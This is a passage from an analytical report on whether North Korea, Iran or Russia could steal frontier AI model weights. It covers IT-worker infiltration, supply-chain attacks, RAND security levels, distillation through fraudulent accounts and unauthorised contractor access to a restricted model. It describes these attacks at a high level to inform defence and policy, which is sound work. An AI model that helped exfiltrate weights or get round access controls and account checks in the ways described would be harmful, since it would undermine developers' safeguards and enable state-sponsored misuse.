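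Mandiant lists AI among the industries that North Korean IT workers targeted in Europe in 2024, and found that one of their projects in Britain was an AI web application. According to the MSMT, some North Korean hackers, including members of Kimsuky, a group known mainly for espionage, also apply for remote jobs at AI companies. 38 North describes a worker who got an interview with an AI-focused organisation through a recruiter in Florida and used a language model to answer the technical questions. About 20 other companies with AI roles contacted the same worker that day. This account rests on one investigator's unpublished notes from March 2025, and it does not say that anyone hired the worker.

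No company or government has publicly confirmed that a North Korean IT worker held a job at a frontier developer. Anthropic has said that people using false identities have sought jobs there, which suggests that somebody is trying. The term "AI-focused" also covers thousands of companies, most of which use other companies' models and have no valuable weights of their own.

### Attacks on shared software

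In 2026 North Korean hackers got malicious code into software that AI developers use, according to three large technology companies. Programmers rely on free packages that other people maintain, and their systems often download updates automatically. A hacker who takes over one maintainer's account can reach everyone who installs the next version.

On March 31, 2026, hackers infected versions of Axios, a software package with more than 100 million downloads a week. Google linked the campaign to a North Korean group, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the unrelated news site Axios. OpenAI was one of many organisations affected. An automated process it uses to certify its Mac applications as genuine downloaded and ran an infected version.

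OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published ten days later, said the company had found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. The malicious code probably had not stolen the certificate that proves an application comes from OpenAI, but the company replaced the certificate anyway and brought in outside investigators. It blamed an error in its own setup. OpenAI then sped up new protections, but by June it was replacing certificates again after an attack through another set of packages, according to *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*.

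In July, Amazon linked the Axios attack to several earlier ones, including a September 2025 attack on two packages that reached about 10 percent of cloud environments within two hours. It blamed Sapphire Sleet, the group that the MSMT calls CryptoCore, but with only medium confidence, according to *AWS Blames North Korean Group for npm Supply Chain Attacks* (Muncaster, 2026). Muncaster does not list TanStack among the attacks. He also quotes Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep, who thinks companies should leave attribution to governments and law enforcement.

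Microsoft was more confident about the attack on Mastra, a free toolkit for building AI applications and agents. In June 2026 hackers used a maintainer's account to infect more than 140 of its packages. Palmer (2026) reported in *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea* that Microsoft attributed the attack to Sapphire Sleet with high confidence, because the servers and methods matched the group's earlier operations. The victims were developers who had installed the packages. In August another attack linked to North Korea hit arrayref, a popular package for the programming language Rust, as Arghire (2026) reported in *Rust Supply Chain Attack Linked to North Korean Hackers*.

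If Google and Amazon are right, North Korean code ran inside OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI developers, and people who expect weight theft can fairly point to that. But the code seems to have got there by accident, because the hackers infected a package that much of the software industry uses and OpenAI happened to be among the users. The Mastra attack was aimed more directly at people who build with AI, but its malicious code looked for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. It also collected browsing history and details of the infected computers, which could have helped the hackers choose targets for a later break-in. Microsoft's findings, as Palmer reports them, don't mention a search for models.

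### Iranian and Russian espionage

Iran and Russia steal technology too, and some of their thefts resemble the theft of model weights more closely than anything North Korea has done. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two Iranians with hacking a Vermont company and stealing software that engineers use to design projectiles. One of them allegedly sold it to Iranian universities and military organizations. Like a trained model, the software was a finished product that buyers could run without the maker's help.

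In 2018 prosecutors charged nine Iranians with stealing more than 31 terabytes of academic data and intellectual property from about 320 universities around the world. They allegedly worked on behalf of the Revolutionary Guards and sold some of the material in Iran.

Russia's intelligence services have broken into some of the best-defended technology companies. Microsoft disclosed in March 2024 that hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service had reached some of its source code and internal systems, using information stolen from staff email. In 2022, American agencies warned that Russian state hackers had taken export-controlled technology from defence contractors. Russia has also used insiders. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for sharing files from the chip companies ASML and NXP with someone in Russia.

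Russia arguably fits this view better than North Korea, because its spies have more experience stealing secrets from large software companies and it has more engineers who could work with a stolen model. North Korea attracts more attention because its thefts are larger and more public.

### From stolen money to stolen weights

Cryptocurrency that North Korea steals from an exchange has value as soon as the country controls it, but a thief who copies model weights still has to get them out of the developer's network, find machines to run them and avoid discovery for long enough to benefit.

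Stealing weights means moving much more data than stealing coins. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Developers of closed models keep the models' sizes secret, and some are probably larger. The state hackers in the Iranian case moved far more data than that, but they took more than four years and averaged about 100 gigabytes per university. Stealing a model the size of Llama 3.1 would mean taking about eight times as much from a single victim, and a frontier developer presumably monitors access to its weights more closely than a university monitors access to its journals.

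The need for hardware is a more serious difference. North Korea can sell stolen ether to a broker in China, but no one has documented a comparable buyer for a model that North Korea cannot run itself. It could still try extortion, which would not require accelerators. In 2024 a North Korean group stole proprietary data from an American aerospace company and demanded 100 bitcoin for its return, according to the MSMT. A developer might pay much more to keep its weights off the internet, but it would have to trust the thief to delete every copy.

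Discovery also hurts a model thief less than a cryptocurrency thief. North Korea can tolerate the world knowing that it robbed Binance, but issuers froze many of the stablecoins it took. A developer that discovered the theft of its model could warn cloud companies to look out for it and strengthen its defences against the next attempt, but nobody could freeze or recover the copy. However, a stolen model becomes less valuable each time somebody releases a better one.

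North Korea's hackers have gone after money and weapons technology for years, and a model that aids hacking would help them get both. But 38 North says the country prefers "the path of least resistance over original development" and often reuses free software with small changes, so it would try a free model before trying to steal OpenAI's weights.

There is therefore much stronger published evidence that North Korea could steal model weights than that it would make doing so a priority. It has broken into well-defended companies through employees, suppliers and shared software, and has stolen technology when it had a use for it. The claim that it would assign its best hackers to stealing weights is a guess. That guess becomes more plausible as closed models pull ahead of free ones at hacking, or if North Korea obtains more accelerators.

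### How much the lack of a public case proves

No public case shows North Korea, Iran or Russia trying to steal a frontier developer's weights. The most prominent American accusation of model copying is that six Chinese companies carried out large-scale distillation, which is a different method from stealing weights. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made the accusation in September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

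People who expect theft reply that a successful one would probably stay secret. Other insider thefts have also been slow to become public. The conspirator in the California case took the defence data by April 2024, and prosecutors announced it in June 2025. The indictment for the thefts from the companies in Atlanta and Serbia was unsealed more than three years after they took place. If a state had copied a model in early 2026, the public might well not learn of it until 2027 or later.

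How far silence should lower an estimate depends on how often such thefts would come out:

chance of a theft, given silence = p × s / (p × s + 1 − p)

Suppose that, before looking at the public record, we put the chance that a theft had happened at 20 percent. If four in five thefts would stay secret, the lack of public reports lowers that estimate only to about 17 percent. If only three in ten would, it falls to about 7 percent. Nobody knows the right values, but the higher secrecy rate seems more reasonable for a careful theft of weights, so the lack of reports is probably weak evidence that no theft has happened.

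Secrecy is less likely to explain the lack of public reports if these states have run a large campaign. North Korea's hackers usually fail many times for each success, and a company that fought off an attack has less reason to hide it. If these states had made ten separate attempts to steal weights, each with an 80 percent chance of staying out of the news, the chance that all ten would stay out is about 11 percent. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against a broad effort like the one North Korea runs against cryptocurrency companies.

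Victims often could not tell what the attackers were after, and this argument depends on their knowing. A fake recruiter's message looks much the same whether the sender wants a cryptocurrency wallet or access to a model's servers. A company that turns away an applicant with a false identity does not learn whether the applicant wanted a salary or had instructions to steal.

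## Whether AI developers could keep state hackers out

Most public discussion of AI developers' defences against hackers uses a five-level security scale that RAND (2024) built from interviews with 32 experts in AI companies, the security industry and government. RAND sorted hacking operations into five classes by the resources behind them. Each security level consists of the protections a developer would need against one class.

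### The five classes of attacker

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, company insiders |
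| 4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

The figures are rough, and the budget covers only the operation itself. Attackers in class 3 and above also have hacking infrastructure they built earlier, and those in classes 4 and 5 can use a state's resources.

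Each security level corresponds to the class with the same number, so a developer at level 3 can probably stop a class 3 operation. RAND is more cautious about the top of the scale. Level 4 should stop "most" standard state operations, and level 5 is a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones. "Most" leaves room for a persistent attacker to get through eventually:

chance that at least one operation succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

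If a developer stopped 98 percent of hacking attempts, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because a developer that catches one attempt can fix the weakness before the next.

### Where the three states fit

RAND classifies operations and leaves readers to decide which class fits the attackers they worry about. The same state can run both cheap and expensive operations.

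North Korea fits class 4 best. A $10 million operation would cost less than 1 percent of the cryptocurrency it stole in 2024. Its hackers have spent months cultivating a single target, and its IT-worker scheme places people inside foreign companies. It probably can't run as many such operations as the leading countries, which RAND credits with more than 100 a year. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking, which would pay for 40 to 80 class 4 operations if it spent the money on nothing else. The estimate is weak because it comes from a 2015 news interview with a defector.

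Class 5 is probably out of North Korea's reach. The country might now be able to find the $1 billion from the Binance theft, but it would also need a thousand specialists with techniques years ahead of public knowledge, and decades of investment in physical and human spying. Little in the public record suggests that it has all of these.

Russia can routinely run class 4 operations and is one of the few countries that could plausibly run a class 5 operation. Its foreign intelligence service has gained access to Microsoft's source code and has long run human agents abroad. Stealing a frontier model would have to compete with military and political targets for these resources, especially during the war in Ukraine.

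Iran is harder to place in RAND's classes. Class 4 includes many intelligence agencies, and the best operations by Iran's agencies would presumably qualify. However, the large Iranian theft described earlier was from universities, which are much easier targets than a frontier developer. A reasonable guess is class 3 for most of Iran's operations and class 4 for a few.

### Where the developers stand

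On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the security reviews. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to Faisal, Reuters could not independently verify the report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating as the Financial Times, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3.

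Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because much of what determines a developer's security level, such as how many employees can access the weights, is visible only from inside. But outsiders can also miss weaknesses, so a review with full access might have produced a lower rating.

Anthropic describes its security as being at about the same level. It activated protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that the security part of ASL-3 covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, according to the security blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

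The same passage puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state hackers who combine several flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, can reliably stop them, although Faisal reports that it is investing heavily to be able to. RAND's class 3 includes insiders such as a senior researcher, so if Anthropic does not protect against its most capable insiders, it falls slightly short of RAND's level 3 by its own description. The disagreement over the rating matters little to whether state hackers could be kept out, since neither side claims that Anthropic could reliably stop them.

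North Korea belongs at least partly in the category that Anthropic excludes. Microsoft reported in August 2024 that a North Korean group had used a previously unknown flaw in the Chrome browser's engine to target people in the cryptocurrency business. But most of the thefts that investigators have reconstructed began with a deceived employee, and Anthropic's defences are better suited to that kind of attack.

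The Risk Report lists ten controls on the weights. They include limits on outgoing data, a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, physical security keys for login, and hourly identity checks for privileged users of Anthropic's cloud systems. Together they should make one employee's stolen password much less useful. A two-person rule can still fail if hackers deceive both approvers, as they did at Bybit. Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well each one works.

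According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder for three reasons. The company is adding computing power at providers whose security varies. AI models are improving faster than defences, which makes attackers more capable. And stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive each time a developer makes its models harder to misuse or distil through its ordinary service.

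Sanctioned states cannot legally buy access to frontier models. Stricter customer checks could lead them to put more effort into stealing model weights, but they could also turn to free models. Developers should still check their customers, but if the checks work well, they should expect more interest in stealing the weights.

Suppliers can weaken a developer's control over its models. In spring 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the models they could reach for about two weeks included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and closed it off within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. The incident is more worrying because the contractors were not state hackers,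 who would presumably have been more careful to avoid notice.

### What the other developers commit to

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, recommends RAND's security levels based on what a model can do. As of 2025 it recommended level 2 for models that could substantially help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. Google's security may well be stronger than these minimums.

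Meta's 2025 framework has no numbered security levels. If Meta judged a model's risk to be critical, it would stop developing the model and limit access to a few experts. It would also protect the model against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The last condition leaves a lot to the company's judgement. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, so state hackers would not need to steal them.

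xAI's 2025 framework has a clearer standard: security good enough to stop a motivated attacker who is not working for a state. This is close to RAND's level 3, and it makes no promise about governments.

None of these commitments would require a developer to keep out North Korea today, unless its model had reached Google DeepMind's threshold for automating AI research. For a model that was very good at hacking but had not reached that threshold, Google DeepMind recommended level 2. RAND's benchmark for that level does not cover insiders, such as a North Korean IT worker with a job at the company, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at level 2.

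These policies also base a model's protection on the harm it could do in general, regardless of which attackers would want it. A model that can find flaws in financial software would be worth much more to North Korea than one that can help with biology, but the framework recommends the same level of security for both.

### Can a poor state be a strong attacker?

Google DeepMind chose level 2 for models that could help make weapons partly because it assumes that actors with modest resources are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. The reasoning seems to be that expert help with such weapons matters most to people who lack expertise, and they are rarely skilled enough to break into Google. A government that could steal the model would benefit less, because it probably already has scientists who know what they could learn from it.

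This assumption is sensible for individuals and small groups. A lone extremist would be in class 1 or 2, and level 2 should stop most operations of that kind. North Korea does not disprove the assumption, because its hacking resources are not modest, but it does show that a country's overall wealth is an unreliable guide to what its hackers can do.

RAND's budget figures help explain how this can happen. A state that has already trained its hackers, built their infrastructure and learned how to deceive recruiters does not pay for these things again with each operation. RAND makes this point about state attackers in general, and warns that estimates based on the full cost of an attack can be misleading. Stealing cryptocurrency also paid for much of North Korea's preparation while giving its hackers practice.

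The second half of the reasoning, that capable thieves don't need the model, is weaker. It holds fairly well for weapons, because North Korea already has nuclear weapons and an experienced weapons programme, so a model that helps beginners would add little. It holds much less well for hacking, because a model that finds software flaws would help experts too, and North Korea could use that help to steal money.

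A stolen model could also reach people who couldn't have stolen it themselves, for example if North Korea published the weights after a failed extortion attempt or sold a copy to a criminal group. Estimates of who might misuse a model should therefore include anyone a thief might pass it to.

Poverty does limit how many serious attempts North Korea can make. RAND's class 4 operation would occupy 100 skilled people for a year, and North Korea could use the same people to rob cryptocurrency exchanges. A planner might give up a chance at another theft like the one from Bybit to get a model that a free one could match within months. North Korea will therefore probably try rarely, but developers can't assume from this that an attempt would fail.

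### What levels 4 and 5 would add

Level 3 is already demanding. A company must keep the weights in a few controlled places, let staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult, and run a programme to detect disloyal insiders. It must also have two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

| | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Separate storage for the weights, with few connections | A completely isolated network, except for copies serving customers |
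| Outgoing data | Hardware limits how fast data can leave | Strict limits on any connection to the isolated network |
| Hardware | Chips that keep the weights encrypted while they work; special hardware for every outside connection | Formal proofs that key components work as designed; only extremely reliable suppliers |
| People | Vetting of investors and others with influence; occasional integrity tests for staff | Supervised access for everyone; protection equal to that for top-secret material |
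| Independent layers of security | Four | Eight |

Limits on outgoing data are probably the easiest of these to understand, because a model's weights are very large and its answers are small:

time to send out the weights = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate of outgoing data

If a server writes 10,000 tokens a second for customers, at about four bytes each, and its hardware lets out no more data than that, sending out the 810 gigabytes of the largest Llama 3.1 model would take nearly eight months. A limit on a whole building with a thousand such servers would have to allow a thousand times as much traffic, enough to send out the model in less than six hours. Limiting each server therefore gives much more protection. A hardware limit is also safer than a software limit, which an attacker who had taken over the software could turn off.

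RAND reported a "heated debate" among its experts about such limits. Some thought they were an extremely useful safeguard with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. The experts presumably disagreed partly about what counts as legitimate work. Customers need only the model's answers, but researchers often move large files while they change and test a model, so a tight limit would slow them down.

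Confidential computing, in which chips keep data encrypted during use, had much broader support. RAND's experts saw it as an important next step, although it was not ready for large-scale use in mid-2024. It should prevent even someone who controls the machine from reading the weights. Anthropic could then rely less on the staff of its providers, whose security is uneven. The technique would not help if the attacker knew of a flaw in the chip.

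RAND concluded that level 5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The main difficulty is that customers reach frontier models over the internet, and RAND did not think anyone could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states. Of the three states in this report, Russia might therefore be able to get past the defenses of almost any commercial developer. North Korea and Iran are more likely to be limited to class 4 operations, so level 4 would matter most for keeping them out.

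### What the extra security costs

Nobody appears to have published a dollar estimate of what stronger security would cost AI companies. ynet reports that it could be very expensive, and RAND's comparison of security levels suggests that the cost rises steeply from one level to the next. RAND's researchers give the most detail on how stronger security would slow work down and make it less convenient.

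In 2024 RAND listed urgent steps for frontier developers, most of them level 3 measures. It thought companies could take most of these steps within about a year if they made them a priority, but that defences against the strongest states might take about five years. More than two years later, the reviewers put OpenAI and Anthropic no higher than level 3. Either the work has been harder than RAND expected or the companies haven't given it enough priority, and the public evidence doesn't settle which.

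At Level 4, the security team could overrule other parts of the company, and preventing leaks would take priority over other goals. RAND's experts disagreed particularly about how many people should have permission to access the weights. Some insisted that the weights would be secure only if the number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or not worth the drawbacks. Better software would ease the problem by letting researchers run experiments with the weights without being able to copy them.

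At level 5, a company would accept outages for the sake of security. Engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in the service.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), says a company's know-how would be even harder to protect than its weights. Weights are files that a company can lock away, but ideas for training better models are in people's heads, conversations and documents. Strong protection might mean closed facilities, government-style background checks and limits on researchers' travel. The study does not recommend these measures for every company, and says a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas.

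That combination would suit the threat from North Korea quite well. North Korea is short of accelerators, so it should prefer finished weights to training methods. China could make much better use of the methods.

### Is it worth paying?

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the developers could do much more. She pointed to a gap between what they say about the risks and what they spend on security, and told the Financial Times that the law or the government should require more of them, according to Faisal. Rosen also wants urgent improvements. Neuberger and Rosen have both worked on national security for the US government, so they are used to thinking about state attackers, but neither would lose out if stricter security slowed a company's research.

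RAND takes no position on which models need which security level. One view among its experts was that level 3 was enough against every attacker, and another was that no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation. Either view would leave little reason to pay for level 5. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its precautions may slow innovation and make models less widely available.

A rough way to compare the cost with the benefit is:

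extra security is worth its cost if (yearly risk without it − yearly risk with it) × harm from a theft > yearly cost

Suppose that level 4 costs a developer $1 billion a year, including the cost of slower research, and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5 percent to 1 percent. It would then be worth paying for if a theft did more than $25 billion of harm. These numbers are invented, but the example helps explain why a company and a government could disagree. If North Korea stole a model and used it to rob exchanges and banks, the victims would bear most of the loss. The developer would suffer embarrassment and perhaps lawsuits, but it wouldn't lose customers to North Korea.

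A Chinese company could use a stolen model to compete for the developer's customers, so developers have a stronger commercial reason to defend against China than against North Korea. Because most of the defences are the same, a company that reached level 4 because of China would also be much better protected against North Korea.

The best argument against paying for level 4 is that its benefits may not last. If a free model will match a closed one within months, strong protection helps only for those months. It is much more valuable for models with abilities that nobody plans to release, and a developer could reasonably save the strictest measures for those. But a company can't build isolated storage or vet its staff in the weeks after it discovers that a new model is unusually dangerous, so it would have to start well before it knew which models needed the protection.

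### Who could enforce a standard?

The main argument for a common rule is that a developer that reaches level 4 alone bears all the cost, while a thief can look for a comparable model at a less careful company. Google DeepMind has written that its precautions would do the most good if other developers adopted comparable ones. Anthropic has also come to treat the problem as one for the whole industry, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate section of recommendations for all developers.

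RAND described its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Several of its benchmarks, however, refer to rules that the US government already enforces on other companies, and these provide models for enforcement:

- Level 3 uses the security rules for contractors that handle sensitive government information. It also looks ahead to the top grade of a Defense Department certification scheme, and a contractor without the right grade can lose the contract.
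- Level 4 requires compliance with the strictest standard in FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services before federal agencies use them.
- Level 5 calls for protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, where the government vets the people and approves the buildings.

The first two give the government power over a company only as a customer. This would have some effect on developers that want defence work, but a company could decide that government contracts were not worth the trouble. The third gives the government much more control, including over whom a company may hire, and frontier developers employ many researchers from abroad. A law that applied to every developer above some threshold would also cover companies that turn down government contracts, but not developers in other countries.

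Any of these would need inspectors with access to the companies' systems, which would also address Anthropic's objection to the recent ratings. Anthropic's policy already sets terms, including access, for outside reviewers of its risk reports. Letting a skilled team try to steal the weights, as RAND recommends from level 3 upwards, would be a better test than a checklist, and the results could go to a regulator. Publishing a full account would help attackers, but the regulator could publish the level each company reached without explaining how the testers got in.

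## The view that they do not need to steal weights

Some analysts think North Korea can get most of what it wants from AI without stealing a model. Recorded Future's April 2026 article *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI* makes this case. Lazarus is a common name for North Korea's hackers, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. According to the article, North Korea has no race to win and needs only "a 20-30% productivity gain in existing operations".

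Robbing a cryptocurrency exchange takes a lot of skilled labour, from researching targets to laundering the money. A language model can help with much of this, and Recorded Future expects it mainly to let junior hackers do the work of senior ones. Many models could do this, so it matters little which one North Korea uses.

If North Korea steals about $1 billion in a typical year, a 20 to 30 percent gain in its hackers' output would be worth $200 million to $300 million before laundering costs. This assumes that income grows in proportion to output. That is fairly reasonable for smaller thefts, which depend on contacting many people. It is a weaker assumption for the largest thefts, because only a few exchanges hold billions of dollars.

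Recorded Future does not explain where the 20 to 30 percent comes from. It also sells intelligence about hackers, so it has a commercial reason to stress the threat. Its main example, the Bybit theft, is doubtful too, because the article describes months of patient work beforehand, whereas the MSMT's account allows about three weeks at most. If the MSMT is right, there was less preparation time for AI to save.

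The article is mostly about unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos and does not discuss model weights. It calls North Korea the state with the most to gain from such access. It therefore supports the claim that North Korea could profit from many different models, but not that the country would be indifferent to the best one.

### Free models on their own machines

In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky, the North Korean espionage group, was running language models on its own servers. Genians had spent months studying logs from machines the group used to control its attacks. The hackers had installed three free programs for running models and connected one to a collection of their documents. They had also gathered software for building AI into their tools, including components for running models on graphics processors.

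Genians found no sign that the group had trained a model. The logs contained neither the large datasets that training requires nor the files it would have produced. They did contain Korean-language tutorials from blogs and online forums, several of them introductory. Genians concluded that the hackers were still learning how to use existing AI in their operations.

The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* treats this as a deliberate effort to avoid commercial providers, which record what users do and look for abuse. The logs only partly support this, because the same operators also used ChatGPT and a commercial AI coding tool. In at least one case they wrote a question in Korean, translated it and pasted the English into ChatGPT. They seem to have used whatever was convenient.

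The attribution rests mainly on North Korean spellings in the operators' typing and on methods that match earlier Kimsuky campaigns. The Next Web notes that nobody could independently verify the findings, and Genians sells the kind of security software that its report recommends. Genians does not identify the models that Kimsuky ran. They could have been small enough to run on a single ordinary computer, and much less capable than the best models available for download.

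A developer cannot enforce rules on a model that runs on someone else's machine, and some open-weight models are released with few rules. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes how the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible military uses.

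Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, but few developers test for this before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to such models. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four proposals, and most met none.

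Hackers may not need their own machines to run AI models. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying open models that other people had put online, according to Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*. They found thousands of installations and warned that criminals could take over the computers running them. The research concerns hackers in general and does not show that a sanctioned state has done this.

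### Accounts under false names

The leading American developers turn away users in sanctioned states, but a user abroad with a false name can look like any other customer. OpenAI announced in February 2025 that it had banned accounts with apparent links to North Korean hackers and to the IT-worker scheme. Anthropic announced similar bans that August. The bans show that North Korean users had been able to open accounts, though the companies caught some of them.

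The Chinese distillation campaigns provide the best public evidence of how much access false accounts can provide. According to Just Security, Anthropic found that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Commercial middlemen supplied the access. One managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

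These figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so a company that looked only for unusually heavy users would have missed most of the accounts. Anthropic has responded with software that looks for patterns across its traffic and stricter checks on the types of account that the middlemen exploited most.

A few North Korean hackers would send far fewer requests than a company collecting training data, which makes them harder to catch. But their requests would be easier to spot, because asking for help with malicious software is suspicious on its own, while most questions in a distillation campaign look harmless.

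North Korean IT workers already get hired under other people's identities, and a check that an AI company can complete in a few minutes is unlikely to be stricter than a job interview.

### Access through a contractor

According to Recorded Future, a group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its program for limiting the model to vetted partners. One member worked for a contractor and had legitimate credentials. The group guessed the model's online address from how Anthropic had named earlier ones.

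Recorded Future relied on press reports and did not investigate the incident itself. The reports described the group as enthusiasts who were not using the model to cause harm. The incident may overlap with data-labelling contractors' access to Mythos Preview that spring, although accounts differ on how the users got in. Nobody has linked the incident or the contractors' access to North Korea.

Recorded Future argues that the incident matters to North Korea anyway, because a limited release is only as secure as the least careful company that takes part. Each partner has contractors whose employees have working credentials, and one of those employees could be a North Korean IT worker. This is a reasonable inference, though no public case shows a worker using a job to reach a restricted model.

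Access to a model hosted by its developer is worth less than a copy of the weights, because the developer can monitor use and cut it off at any time. But the state doesn't need its own accelerators to use a hosted model, and for a state with few of them, that could more than make up for the risk of losing access.

### Distillation, and who benefits from it

On September 8, 2026, American security agencies accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of large-scale distillation. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also listed which American models each company had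 used and how it had disguised its requests.

According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". This is probably the most contested part of the accusation. When Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3, the newsletter Interconnects credited steady work on data, algorithms, model design and training environments, with far fewer resources than the leading American developers have. Just Security, which wants sanctions on the companies, concedes that outsiders cannot easily measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations earlier in the year, according to TechRadar.

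To do the same, a sanctioned state would need many false accounts, accelerators for training, and engineers who could turn the answers into a better model. North Korea has shown that it can manage false identities on a large scale. Genians found North Korean hackers reading introductory tutorials, which suggests that at least this group is far from having the necessary accelerators and engineers. Russia is a more plausible candidate, because companies such as Yandex and Sberbank already train their own language models.

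Neither country has much reason to steal weights. All six accused companies have published the weights of at least some of their models, so anyone can download them for free. If the American agencies are right about how those models were made, North Korea already gets some of the ability of closed American models this way. Just Security points out that the copies do not necessarily keep the original developers' safeguards.

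This also affects how much American measures against distillation would matter to North Korea. If they worked, Chinese open-weight models would presumably improve more slowly, and the capability gap between free and stolen models would grow.

### How far behind the free models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days, using a composite index of general ability:

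lag = date of comparison − date when a public closed model first reached the same score

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model on December 3, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

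Other researchers have used different methods. *Open-weight models* collects estimates by the research group Epoch AI, including one for hacking ability alone. The British government's AI Security Institute tested models on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared how long a task the two kinds of model could complete, though Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and separates the public ones from those with secret questions.

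| What the researchers compared | How far open-weight models lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
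| Hacking, British tests | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The gap is probably larger on private benchmarks because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. Estimates based on public tests may therefore make open models look better than they are. All of these estimates also leave out unreleased models. A thief who broke into a frontier developer might find one, which would make a successful theft more valuable than the table suggests.

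For North Korea, the figures on hacking matter most. The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to be wider in hacking than in general ability, but it has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

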